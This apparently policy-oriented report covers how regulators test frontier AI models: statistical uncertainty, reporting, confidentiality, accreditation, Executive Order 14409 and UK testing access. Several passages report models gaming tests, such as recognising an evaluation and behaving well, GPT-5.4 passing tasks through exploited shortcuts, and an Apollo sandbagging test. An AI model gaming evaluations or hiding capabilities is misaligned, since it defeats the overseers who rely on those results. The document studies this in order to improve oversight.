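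When models can recognise a test of behaviour, it is mainly the good results that become less reliable. Suppose one model in ten would misuse its access to a company's systems, and a test catches 80 per cent of these harmful models and never fails a harmless one. A model that passes then has about a 2 per cent chance of being harmful. Now suppose harmful models recognise the test nine times out of ten and behave well whenever they do. The test then catches only 8 per cent of them, and a model that passes has about a 9 per cent chance of being harmful, compared with 10 per cent before the test.

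In a capability test, a model that breaks into the practice network has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the exercise. A low score is weaker evidence that the model is harmless, because the model could have held back. More realistic tests reduce this problem but do not solve it. A regulator should therefore not relax a security level solely because a model did badly or behaved well in a test, and should look for supporting evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in use.

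### Testing a model or a complete system

People usually use a model as part of a product that adds instructions, data, tools, filters and sometimes human approval, each of which can change the result. The office with the invoice-paying agent therefore needs a test of the whole product, not a benchmark score for the underlying model.

A regulator deciding on weight security needs a test of the model without its filters, because a low score from a filtered product does not show that the weights are harmless. Before asking for a test report, an official should decide whether it should cover the model alone or the whole system. The report should then identify the model version and, for a system, the tools and safeguards that the testers used.

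The Network's document is about models. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has published separate advice on systems. According to UK AISI's summary, the advice recommends identifying the relevant risks, building a realistic test environment and measuring how the system reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For instance, an agent might read confidential files while paying the right supplier, and a test that checked only the payment would miss this.

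In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft of a more general method, which describes four stages for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. This flexibility should help organisations with needs as different as those of a hospital and a tax office, but two organisations could follow the framework and produce results that can't be compared.

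### What still lacks a common method

The Network's document leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and propensities (how a model tends to behave), as well as assessments by subject experts, studies of human uplift and open-world evaluations. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, notes that it also does not cover building new evaluations or interpreting results.

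Tests of agents need a common method most urgently. The regulator's network exercise is one such test, since the model must use tools and make many decisions in a row. Its result depends on the software that connects the model to those tools, the time allowed and the practice network itself. Two institutes that made different choices about these could reach different conclusions about the same model. The Network has said that it will pay particular attention to agents in its next set of best practices.

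A human uplift study measures how much a model improves people's ability to do something compared with what they could already do, for example with an internet search. This is often what matters for policy, because many dangerous-capability thresholds describe help to criminals or small groups. Researchers can measure uplift by randomly assigning participants to work with or without the model. If 30 per cent of participants with the model and 20 per cent of those without it complete a task, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

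Such trials are difficult to run well. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines the methodological problems and possible solutions. For example, participants without the model may secretly use another one, which would make the uplift look smaller. For chemical and biological weapons, researchers must use harmless substitute tasks and then show that success at those predicts success at the real ones. A common method may come fairly soon, at least in the United States. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November and invited comments until 22 February 2027.

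Interpreting results is a smaller gap, because NIST AI 800-2 has a section on analysing and reporting them. A common method for testing safeguards would help buyers compare products, but attackers keep changing their techniques, so testers would need to add new attacks often. An agreed procedure for testing propensities would make results easier to compare, but a pass would remain weak evidence until testers can tell when a model has detected that it is being tested.

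## Analysing and reporting test results

Suppose a law requires SL4 protection for every model that can complete at least 60 per cent of a certain kind of cyberattack exercise. Testers give a new model 400 of these exercises, and it completes 62 per cent. The model seems over the threshold, but it might have completed only 58 per cent of another 400. The regulator needs to know how far off the score could be, and the law needs to specify what happens when the result is unclear.

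### Where the variation comes from

| Source | Why the score changes | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Another set of exercises would be slightly easier or harder | Use more items, from more varied sources |
| Repeated runs | A model may solve an exercise once and fail it the next time | Run each item several times |
| Grader | It accepts some failures or rejects some successes | Have people regrade a sample |
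| Prompt, tools and budget | Some set-ups help the model more than others | Vary them and report each result |
| Laboratory | Each one makes its own choices about all of the above | Have several laboratories test the same model |

Differences between items and between runs average out as testers collect more data. The other effects can push every result in the same direction, in which case a larger test gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. For example, a grader that rejects one in ten real successes will report a true success rate of 69 per cent as 62 per cent, however many exercises it marks.

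A low token limit, which caps how much text a model can process in one attempt, also lowers scores. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of the institute's tasks only after testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, which most criminals could afford. A regulator that tested only at the lower limit could exempt a dangerous model.

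### What NIST AI 800-3 adds to a plain average

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two meanings of an average score. The score can mean benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, or generalised accuracy, which is its performance on the wider range of similar questions.

If a benchmark has 400 exercises, testers can measure a model's benchmark accuracy almost exactly by running those exercises many times. The model's generalised accuracy, meaning its accuracy across similar tasks in general, stays uncertain because the testers have still tried only 400 exercises. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar tasks. A law on cyberattacks should specify generalised accuracy, since attackers will not limit themselves to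 the testers' exercises.

NIST also demonstrates a method that is common in other sciences but rare in AI testing, the generalised linear mixed model. It estimates how capable each AI model is and how difficult each question is. In its simplest form, the equation is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and log is the natural logarithm. An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27 per cent chance for one of difficulty 2. Software finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the answers. It treats the difficulties as a sample from a wider range, which lets it estimate performance on questions outside the test.

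NIST tried this on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. The accuracy figures were similar to plain averages, but the uncertainty was smaller. The method also showed that the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to which questions were hard for the models.

Analysis can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logic, but their results on each question were more consistent for the tables. This matters for security because an attacker who can retry gains more from a model that fails at random than from one that always fails the same tasks.

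Some methods give a smaller uncertainty than a plain average, but they depend on extra assumptions that testers can only partly check. A judge or developer can recalculate a plain average in minutes. For a legal decision, testers should report both results and explain any large difference between them.

### Calculating the uncertainty

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a simple formula for the standard error, a measure of how far a score typically falls from the true rate. For n independent items that a model either passes or fails, with a success rate of p, it is:

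standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 62 per cent on 400 items has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 57 to 67 per cent. If testers repeated the test many times with new items, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. The legal threshold of 60 per cent lies inside this interval, so the result does not establish whether the true rate is above or below the threshold.

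The exercises may also be related. Suppose they come in 80 groups of five, with each group set on one practice network. A model that understands a network will probably do well on all five of its exercises, so the fifth result adds less information than an exercise on a new network would. *GYROval* (2026) gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + correlation × (group size − 1)

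With a correlation of 0.5 within groups, the design effect is 3, and the 400 exercises give about as much information as 133 independent ones. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 3, to 4.2 points, and the interval widens to about 54 to 70 per cent. Miller found a larger effect in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The corrected standard error was three times the simple one, which means a design effect of about 9. The correction becomes unreliable with fewer than about 50 groups, so a test of 400 exercises on ten networks would have too few groups.

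Running each item several times helps less than adding new items. In one of Miller's examples, four runs per item narrow the interval by about 30 per cent, and even unlimited runs would narrow it by only about 42 per cent. Testers must average the runs for each item before calculating the interval. If they counted ten runs of 400 exercises as 4,000 independent results, they would get an interval of 60.5 to 63.5 per cent and wrongly conclude that the model was over the threshold.

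To reduce the margin to 2 points on either side, testers would need about 2,260 independent items, or about 6,800 in groups of five. Even then, if the true rate is 62 per cent, about half of tests will score below 62 per cent and leave the threshold inside the interval. For an 80 per cent chance of a clear result, testers would need about 4,600 independent items. By comparison, the full suite of narrow cyber tasks in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* has 96 tasks. Legislators should therefore expect many unclear results if they set a threshold close to the scores that models typically get.

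Regulators also need to compare models, for instance to apply the EU Code's exemption for models inferior to an open one. Suppose a second model completes 67 per cent of the same 400 independent exercises. If testers treat the two scores as unrelated, the interval for the 5-point difference runs from −2 to 12. But models tend to fail the same exercises. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula for paired comparisons gives an interval from 0.3 to 9.7, which only just excludes zero and so shows a difference. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations.

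None of these intervals accounts for differences between laboratories. If several laboratories tested the same model and their results had a standard deviation of 3 points beyond chance variation, the standard error for 400 independent items would be √(2.43² + 3²), or about 3.9 points, and the interval would again be about 54 to 70 per cent.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

When an interval contains the threshold, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of doubt. Two rules that sound similar give opposite results for the model with an interval of 57 to 67 per cent:

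| Rule | Result | Who bears the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Covered unless the upper bound is below 60% | Covered | The developer |
| Covered only if the lower bound is above 60% | Not covered | The public |

"Covered unless" suits severe, irreversible harms, such as the theft of weights. "Covered only if" suits penalties, such as a sales ban, that would badly hurt a developer if the regulator were mistaken, provided the regulator can still act later. One law can use both, in which case the model in the example would need SL4 protection but could stay on the market.

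A regulator can make this choice less arbitrary by comparing the harm from wrongly exempting a model with the harm from wrongly covering it. If wrongly exempting a model would do 20 times as much harm, the regulator should cover any model with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5 per cent) of being over the threshold. If both mistakes were equally harmful, it should cover only models that are more likely than not to be over it.

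The rule also affects how large a test developers want. Under "covered unless", a developer with a fairly harmless model has good reason to pay for a large test, because a narrower interval could exempt the model. Under "covered only if", a developer benefits from a small, imprecise test, so the law would have to set a minimum number of test items.

Either rule must also limit retesting. If a model's true rate is exactly 60 per cent, one test has about a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly exempting it under "covered unless". A developer that could try ten independent tests and submit the best would have a 22 per cent chance. The law should require developers to register each test in advance and to count all the results.

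### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. The first test, ExploitBench, covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, according to NIST. The second test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The exact ExploitBench averages below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

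| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Exploits that could run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not stated | Up to 7 of 10 |

The 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the US models is much too large to be due to chance. Kimi K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain. If ExploitBench only recorded passes and failures, each model's score would have a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points. The margin is probably smaller because ExploitBench evidently gives partial credit, as Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent without completing a full exploit. Kimi K3 also did better in the network attack, which makes the ranking more convincing.

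Small samples limit what the other figures show. Even if the 41 tasks were independent, a result of 0 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 per cent. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. This second range comes from an exact calculation, because the simple formula gives a negative lower bound. All the ExploitBench tasks also involve the same program, so they provide little evidence about attacks on other software.

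The single complete attack may matter more to a regulator than the average. If each attempt cost $50, close to UK AISI's $46 estimate for GLM-5.2, a success rate of one in ten would mean about $500 per successful attack. But the practice network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately included a route for the attacker. The institutes therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone has given it initial access.

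They also placed the models on a common scale, on which a 400-point difference means ten times the odds of solving a task. The Decoder described this as a tenfold increase in probability, which is impossible for any task that a model already solves more than 10 per cent of the time. A tenfold increase in the odds raises a 50 per cent chance to 91 per cent. Kimi K3's position is less certain than the others' because it is based only on ExploitBench. The model's hosting arrangements prevented the institutes from running their full set of tests.

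The assessment applies only to the version tested. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), UK AISI found that Moonshot's successor model, released in October, matched an Anthropic model from June on three new practice networks. A regulator still relying on the July figures would badly underestimate Moonshot's current model.

### NIST's tests with undisclosed data

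In July 2026, NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) platform, which tests models on secret data. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), organisations can submit either a model or an unpublished data set with a task. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with the names of the models. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests so far, and lower scores are better on all of them. *AITE Test Results* gives the first scores, which are for a single example model.

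| Task | Trials | Measure | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the state of a quantum dot, a tiny semiconductor device, from an image | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Judge whether a set of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Spot public safety events in video frames | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

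The genetics score combines the rates at which the model wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects variants in a set. If the score is a simple average of the two, tossing a coin would score 0.5. The example model would then have done worse than chance, and the interval is too narrow for bad luck to explain the result. On the video test, the interval's upper bound is more than three times its lower bound, despite 3,000 trials. This may be because few frames show an emergency, which would leave little data on how often the model misses one.

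The detection cost also depends on how heavily NIST weights a missed emergency against a false alarm. This weighting is a policy judgement, like the choice between the two legal rules, and a fire service might set it differently from a police force.

NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar performance on new data or tasks. The platform is in the first of four phases, and NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests. None of the current tests measures a dangerous capability, so a security regulator cannot use the scores. The regulator could still copy the practice of testing on secret data and publishing an interval with every score.

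### What a report should contain

Canada has published advice on reporting for the international network of testing institutes, now also called the AAIMES Network. The network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system tested, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals in almost every report. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published on 29 May 2026, adds detail for models that use tools. It emphasises the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry.

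The two documents together suggest a minimum report, which the table applies to the Kimi K3 assessment:

| Item | What to state | Kimi K3 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Version, settings and safeguards | Model named; US models had their safeguards disabled |
| Tools and harness | What the model could use, and how | Not described |
| Elicitation | How testers tried to get the best result | Not described, apart from the disabled safeguards |
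| Budget | Attempts, tokens, time and cost | Stated for the network attack only |
| Items | Number, source and grouping | 41 exploit tasks and one network |
| Uncertainty | Interval and how testers calculated it | Intervals for exploits, none for the network attack |
| Checks | Cheating, contamination, refusals and faulty tasks | Safeguards did not block the tests; nothing on cheating or contamination |

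The gaps are understandable in a preliminary assessment, but a legal decision would require the missing details as well as the names of the comparison models. Without those names, another laboratory cannot repeat the comparison. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) describes the models as unnamed.

A report should include the harness and budget because they limit what readers can conclude from a score. OpenAI says that if performance is still improving at the highest budget, testers should call the result a lower bound. The playbook also calls for reports to state whether a test measured the most a model can do, compared models or tested safeguards. Otherwise a regulator could mistake a score from a comparison under standard conditions for the limit of a model's ability.

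Reviewing test runs can change a result by more than its confidence interval suggests. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and without those passes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If a law had set a threshold of 8 hours, the model would have been above it before the review and below it afterwards. Test reports should therefore state how many passes the testers rejected and why.

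Sometimes a check raises a doubt that testers cannot resolve. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by suggesting that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of those samples its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected it was being tested. OpenAI argues that reports should include both findings.

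OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This makes sense for OpenAI's models, because customers and attackers can use Codex too. For comparisons between companies, a regulator should choose the harness (the software that runs the model during a test) and check that it does not favour one developer.

### What to keep confidential

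The Canadian advice is to publish as much as possible but withhold dangerous information in test questions, methods for defeating safeguards, and questions that developers could use for training. It suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the developer.

In the cyberattack example, the public report could describe the practice networks in general terms and give the number of exercises, the budget, the score and the interval. The regulator would receive the transcripts and all the exercises. The developer would receive details of any flaw it needs to fix, but not the exercises reserved for the next test. Releasing even some of the questions is risky because a developer can use them to generate similar training material. Experts still disagree about how many to hold back.

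Secrecy can also hide poor work. OpenAI allows exceptions to its reporting list for "security or confidentiality concerns", which is reasonable but broad enough to let a company leave out an embarrassing result. A regulator could require a written reason for each omission and let an independent reviewer see the withheld material. The tester could publish a cryptographic hash of the secret exercises before the test, so the reviewer can later confirm nobody changed them.

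A developer that faces costly duties will want to challenge the evidence, but it cannot do so properly if it sees only a score. The regulator could let the developer's experts inspect a random sample of the exercises and their grading in a secure room, then drop those exercises from future tests. Each inspection uses up good test material, so the regulator should offer one only when a legal decision depends on the result.

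## Deciding who tests, and under what conditions

Once a regulator has chosen a test and how to interpret the result, it has to decide who will run the test. A developer, a government institute and a private laboratory could all give a model the same 400 cyberattack exercises, but they would have different access to the model and different reasons to want a low score. A government also has to decide whether developers must take part, how much of the process to publish, and how to keep the model from attacking real computers during the test.

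### Developers, governments and independent testers

| | Developer | Government body | Independent third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Complete, from the start of training | Whatever the law or an agreement provides | Whatever the developer allows |
| Expertise | Knows the model best | Knows about threats from secret sources, but pays less than industry | Often strong in one or two fields |
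| Independence | None | Independent of the developer, but not of ministers | Depends on who pays and who controls access |
| Secrecy | Shares nothing sensitive, but can hide bad results | Can use classified material, and may publish little | Has usually signed a nondisclosure agreement |
| Who pays | The developer | Taxpayers | The developer, a donor or a regulator |

Developers will do most of the testing under any arrangement, because they have the model first and can test it repeatedly during training. But they have a conflict of interest, since a high score on a dangerous capability may lead to months of delay or require an expensive new data centre. Even honest staff may stop looking for prompts that would raise a model's score once it has scored below a threshold.

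The AI Security Institute argues that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to build national security information into their tests. An intelligence agency, for instance, may know which techniques foreign hackers used last month and can check whether a model can repeat them. But a government may also have a stake in the results, since ministers may want a domestic company's model on the market quickly or a foreign competitor's model to look bad.

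Third-party testers include METR and Apollo Research. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, from the US think tank IAPS, recommended that outside testers have enough access, independence, expertise and resources. If one of these is missing, the others may be of little use. For example, excellent hackers who get five days with a filtered model will mostly learn how well the filter works.

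It is difficult for a private tester to stay independent when the developer pays for the work and decides whether to invite the tester back. A regulator could reduce this problem by charging every covered developer a fee and choosing the testers itself.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) recommends using all three kinds of tester, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. For the cyberattack exercises, the developer could run all 400 and hand over the transcripts, and a third party could repeat 100 chosen at random. The repeat would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so if the true figure was 62 per cent, it would probably expose a developer that reported 45 but not one that reported 58. If the legal threshold is 60 per cent, a reported score of 58 would therefore need a complete outside test. Government testers could spend their time on such cases and on exercises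 that use secret information.

### What accreditation would require

A regulator that relies on private testers needs a way to tell good ones from bad ones. In other industries, regulators usually ask for accreditation, which is formal recognition that a body is competent to do a stated task. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and Cofrac in France, examine a laboratory's records, interview its staff and watch them work. Three international standards set out what these bodies look for.

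ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing laboratories, such as those that measure leakage current in kettles. To meet the standard, an AI tester would have to show that its method is valid for the intended purpose, estimate the uncertainty of its results, and keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work. It would also have to control its equipment, including the version of every program in the test environment. Laboratories must monitor their results against those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist.

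ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies, whose staff often have to use professional judgement. Visiting a data centre to judge whether its defences amount to SL3 would be this kind of work. The 2012 edition distinguishes three types of inspection body. Type A bodies are independent of the parties involved, type B bodies are in-house and serve only their own organisation, and type C bodies are in-house but also serve others. A company that designed the data centre's defences could not inspect them as a type A body.

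ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for bodies that certify products, such as a particular version of the invoice-paying agent. The person who decides on the certificate must not have carried out the evaluation, and the certifier may not offer consultancy on products it certifies. Many AI security companies sell both advice and testing, so they would have to choose one for each client.

Accreditation covers only the tasks listed in its scope. Accreditation to measure how accurately a classifier sorts images is no evidence that a laboratory can run cyberattack exercises well, so an official should ask for the scope as well as the certificate.

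The bigger difficulty is that accreditation can only confirm that a laboratory uses a valid method, and there are no agreed methods yet for testing dangerous capabilities. A laboratory that tests kettles can calibrate its meter against a reference with a known value, but AI testers have no reference model with an agreed level of hacking ability. The best available substitute is to give several laboratories the same open-weight model and compare their scores, which would at least show if one laboratory's scores were consistently, say, 15 points lower than the others'. Until agreed methods exist, a regulator can still write parts of these standards into its contracts, especially the rules on conflicts of interest, records and uncertainty.

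### Executive Order 14409

The United States has given the main decisions on dangerous cyber capabilities to an intelligence agency. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the White House began to reconsider its hands-off approach after Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos was so good at finding serious software flaws that it was too dangerous to release publicly. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

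Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the order's name for the Department of Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up, among other things, a classified benchmarking process. The process was to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes this determination. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but does not need their agreement.

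The other was a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

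The government must protect the developer's secrets during this access, including from its own insiders. The order also states that the section does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Several details limit what this process can achieve. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still satisfy the framework. The period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the process would not identify a model that hacks poorly but could help someone make a nerve agent. NIST, which employs the government's measurement specialists, has only a consulting role through the Secretary of Commerce.

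A month is enough for automated exercises if testers have built them in advance, but it is too short for most studies of human uplift, because researchers have to recruit and train participants and give them time to work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear who should do some of the technical work.

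How voluntary the process is depends on what else the government can do to a company that refuses. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that has seen this may find it hard to refuse a request for 30 days' access. Licensing would at least give the developer published criteria and a right of appeal, whereas the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

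### CAISI's agreements and the unpublished framework

CAISI tests models under separate agreements with developers, and these have covered five developers since May 2026. The original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all frontier developers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was also unclear what standards CAISI would use for its evaluations.

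American developers may therefore deal with two groups of government testers, one that does mostly unclassified work and one that applies a secret benchmark. The two could reach different conclusions about the same model, though closer management might prevent this. In October, Reuters relayed a report that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had six months earlier invited the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to co-manage the centre. Cairncross and Kratsios are also among those involved in Executive Order 14409. The arrangement links the two kinds of testing more closely, but it also moves the centre closer to the White House.

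The administration finished the voluntary framework on time. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* on 4 August that talks on the next steps were under way. But Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics, or when companies would begin to use the framework. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

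After a White House meeting with large technology companies on 4 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would exempt cheaper open models. This would spare small developers from vetting, but a model's cost is a poor guide to its hacking ability, and a government cannot withdraw an open model after release. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework addresses this problem, for example by testing any cheap model that does well on public benchmarks.

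A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the text of the review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects that large companies have seen the rules while most open-source developers have not. A company that knows the criteria can plan its training runs, security and release dates around them, while a competitor that doesn't may discover a problem only when it is ready to launch.

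### Who checks the people who set the threshold

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, raises a different objection, that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. This would still be a problem if the White House published the framework. Nobody outside the process is responsible for catching errors. If the NSA's exercises contained a fault that made every model fail one stage of an attack, the agency would set its threshold using those scores, compare new models with it and find nothing wrong.

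The federation proposes to solve this by using federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are non-profit bodies, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a security centre run by MITRE, that work mainly for government agencies under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and staff who know both AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for government use.

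The federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners. The order gives none, so a hospital or power company that is refused early access has no way to know why. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have the necessary contracts and facilities.

This proposal would probably catch technical mistakes like the faulty exercises, but it would do less to counter political pressure. The Department of Defense sponsors several of the centres and also contains the NSA, so an assessor might hesitate to tell its main customer that the benchmark is poor. Letting the assessor also report to Congress would help.

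There are good reasons for secrecy besides keeping the exercises out of training data. The benchmark may include software flaws that nobody has repaired, or reveal which attacks the NSA knows about. Even a precise threshold could help a foreign agency decide which models are worth stealing. But the government doesn't need to hide the whole framework. It could publish the capabilities it tests, the procedure and timetable, the rule for unclear results and the number of models it has designated, while keeping the exercises and individual results secret. NIST does something similar on its AITE platform.

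### Testing by consent in the United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute has well-established technical staff and publishes far more about its methods than the NSA does. Under its original name, the AI Safety Institute, it undertook to assess new models before and after deployment. It can always test a released model as an ordinary customer, but it needs the developer's consent to test one before release or without its safeguards, because it has no legal power to demand access.

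In September 2026, the institute found that it also needed the US government's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing *Politico*, reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the purpose was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

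On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government. Almost three weeks had passed since the September launch, so if a model had turned out to help attackers break into British hospitals, the UK would have lost most of the time early access is supposed to provide.

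A legal power to demand access would strengthen the UK government's position, but it might not have solved this problem, because the companies would have had to choose between a British law and a request from their own government. The UK could threaten to keep an untested model off its market, but that would also deny the model to British businesses and to the officials who use AI to find flaws in government systems.

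Voluntary testing also has advantages. Developers can discuss weaknesses with the AI Security Institute without worrying that everything they say will become evidence against them, and they may offer engineers' time and internal versions of models that would be hard to specify in law. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute states that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, and hopes that practices agreed with them can later inform formal standards. These advantages disappear when a company refuses testing, and the company with the worst test results has the most reason to refuse. A sensible compromise would be to keep the cooperative arrangement and add a reserve power to demand access, by a deadline, to models likely to have dangerous capabilities. Ministers are considering stronger rules on AI incidents through the Cyber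 Security and Resilience Bill, but incident reports arrive only after a harm or near miss.

### Proposals for mandatory testing

On 8 December 2026, Microsoft called for laws requiring government testing of the most advanced models before release (Reuters, *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI*, 2026). The company wants governments to set safety and robustness standards and use the test results to decide what may go ahead. It also proposes gradually stricter limits on AI that conducts AI research without meaningful human oversight. If other capabilities become too dangerous, a government could first ask for more information or safeguards and, if necessary, restrict the developer's access to computing power.

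According to *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026), the law Microsoft seeks would allow officials to halt frontier releases by mid-2027 and prohibit companies from building AI designed to break encryption. *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) adds that cloud providers would have to know which customers were accessing AI models. This requirement would apply to Microsoft itself, one of the largest cloud providers.

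Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

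The two proposals differ most in their timing. Microsoft's compulsory test and the voluntary access under Executive Order 14409 both come before release. But a developer can use a new model within the company for months, where it may write code, run experiments and reach internal systems. The AI Security Institute says risks are now emerging earlier, during development. Amodei's waiting period and resident evaluators would cover this stage, but they would be more intrusive because the evaluators would see a company's research plans as well as its finished model.

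Critics suspect that both companies propose such plans out of self-interest. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves and keep competitors out. The concern is reasonable, because a testing programme that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns $50 million. Microsoft's plan might also burden its rivals more than Microsoft, since it would apply to "frontier-defining models" and Microsoft's own models have usually not been the most capable.

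Supporters can reply that a rule limited to the frontier would not affect most small companies, and that Microsoft wants governments to keep authority over requirements and decisions even where they build on industry practice. The present system is not free of capture either. If large companies have read a secret framework and their smaller competitors have not, a public law with the same requirements for everyone would give the large companies less of an advantage. Whether a law amounts to capture depends mainly on who writes the tests, who pays for them and whether a new company can pass them. Legislators could scale the fees to revenue, publish the criteria and ask developers' employees for technical advice without letting them vote on thresholds.

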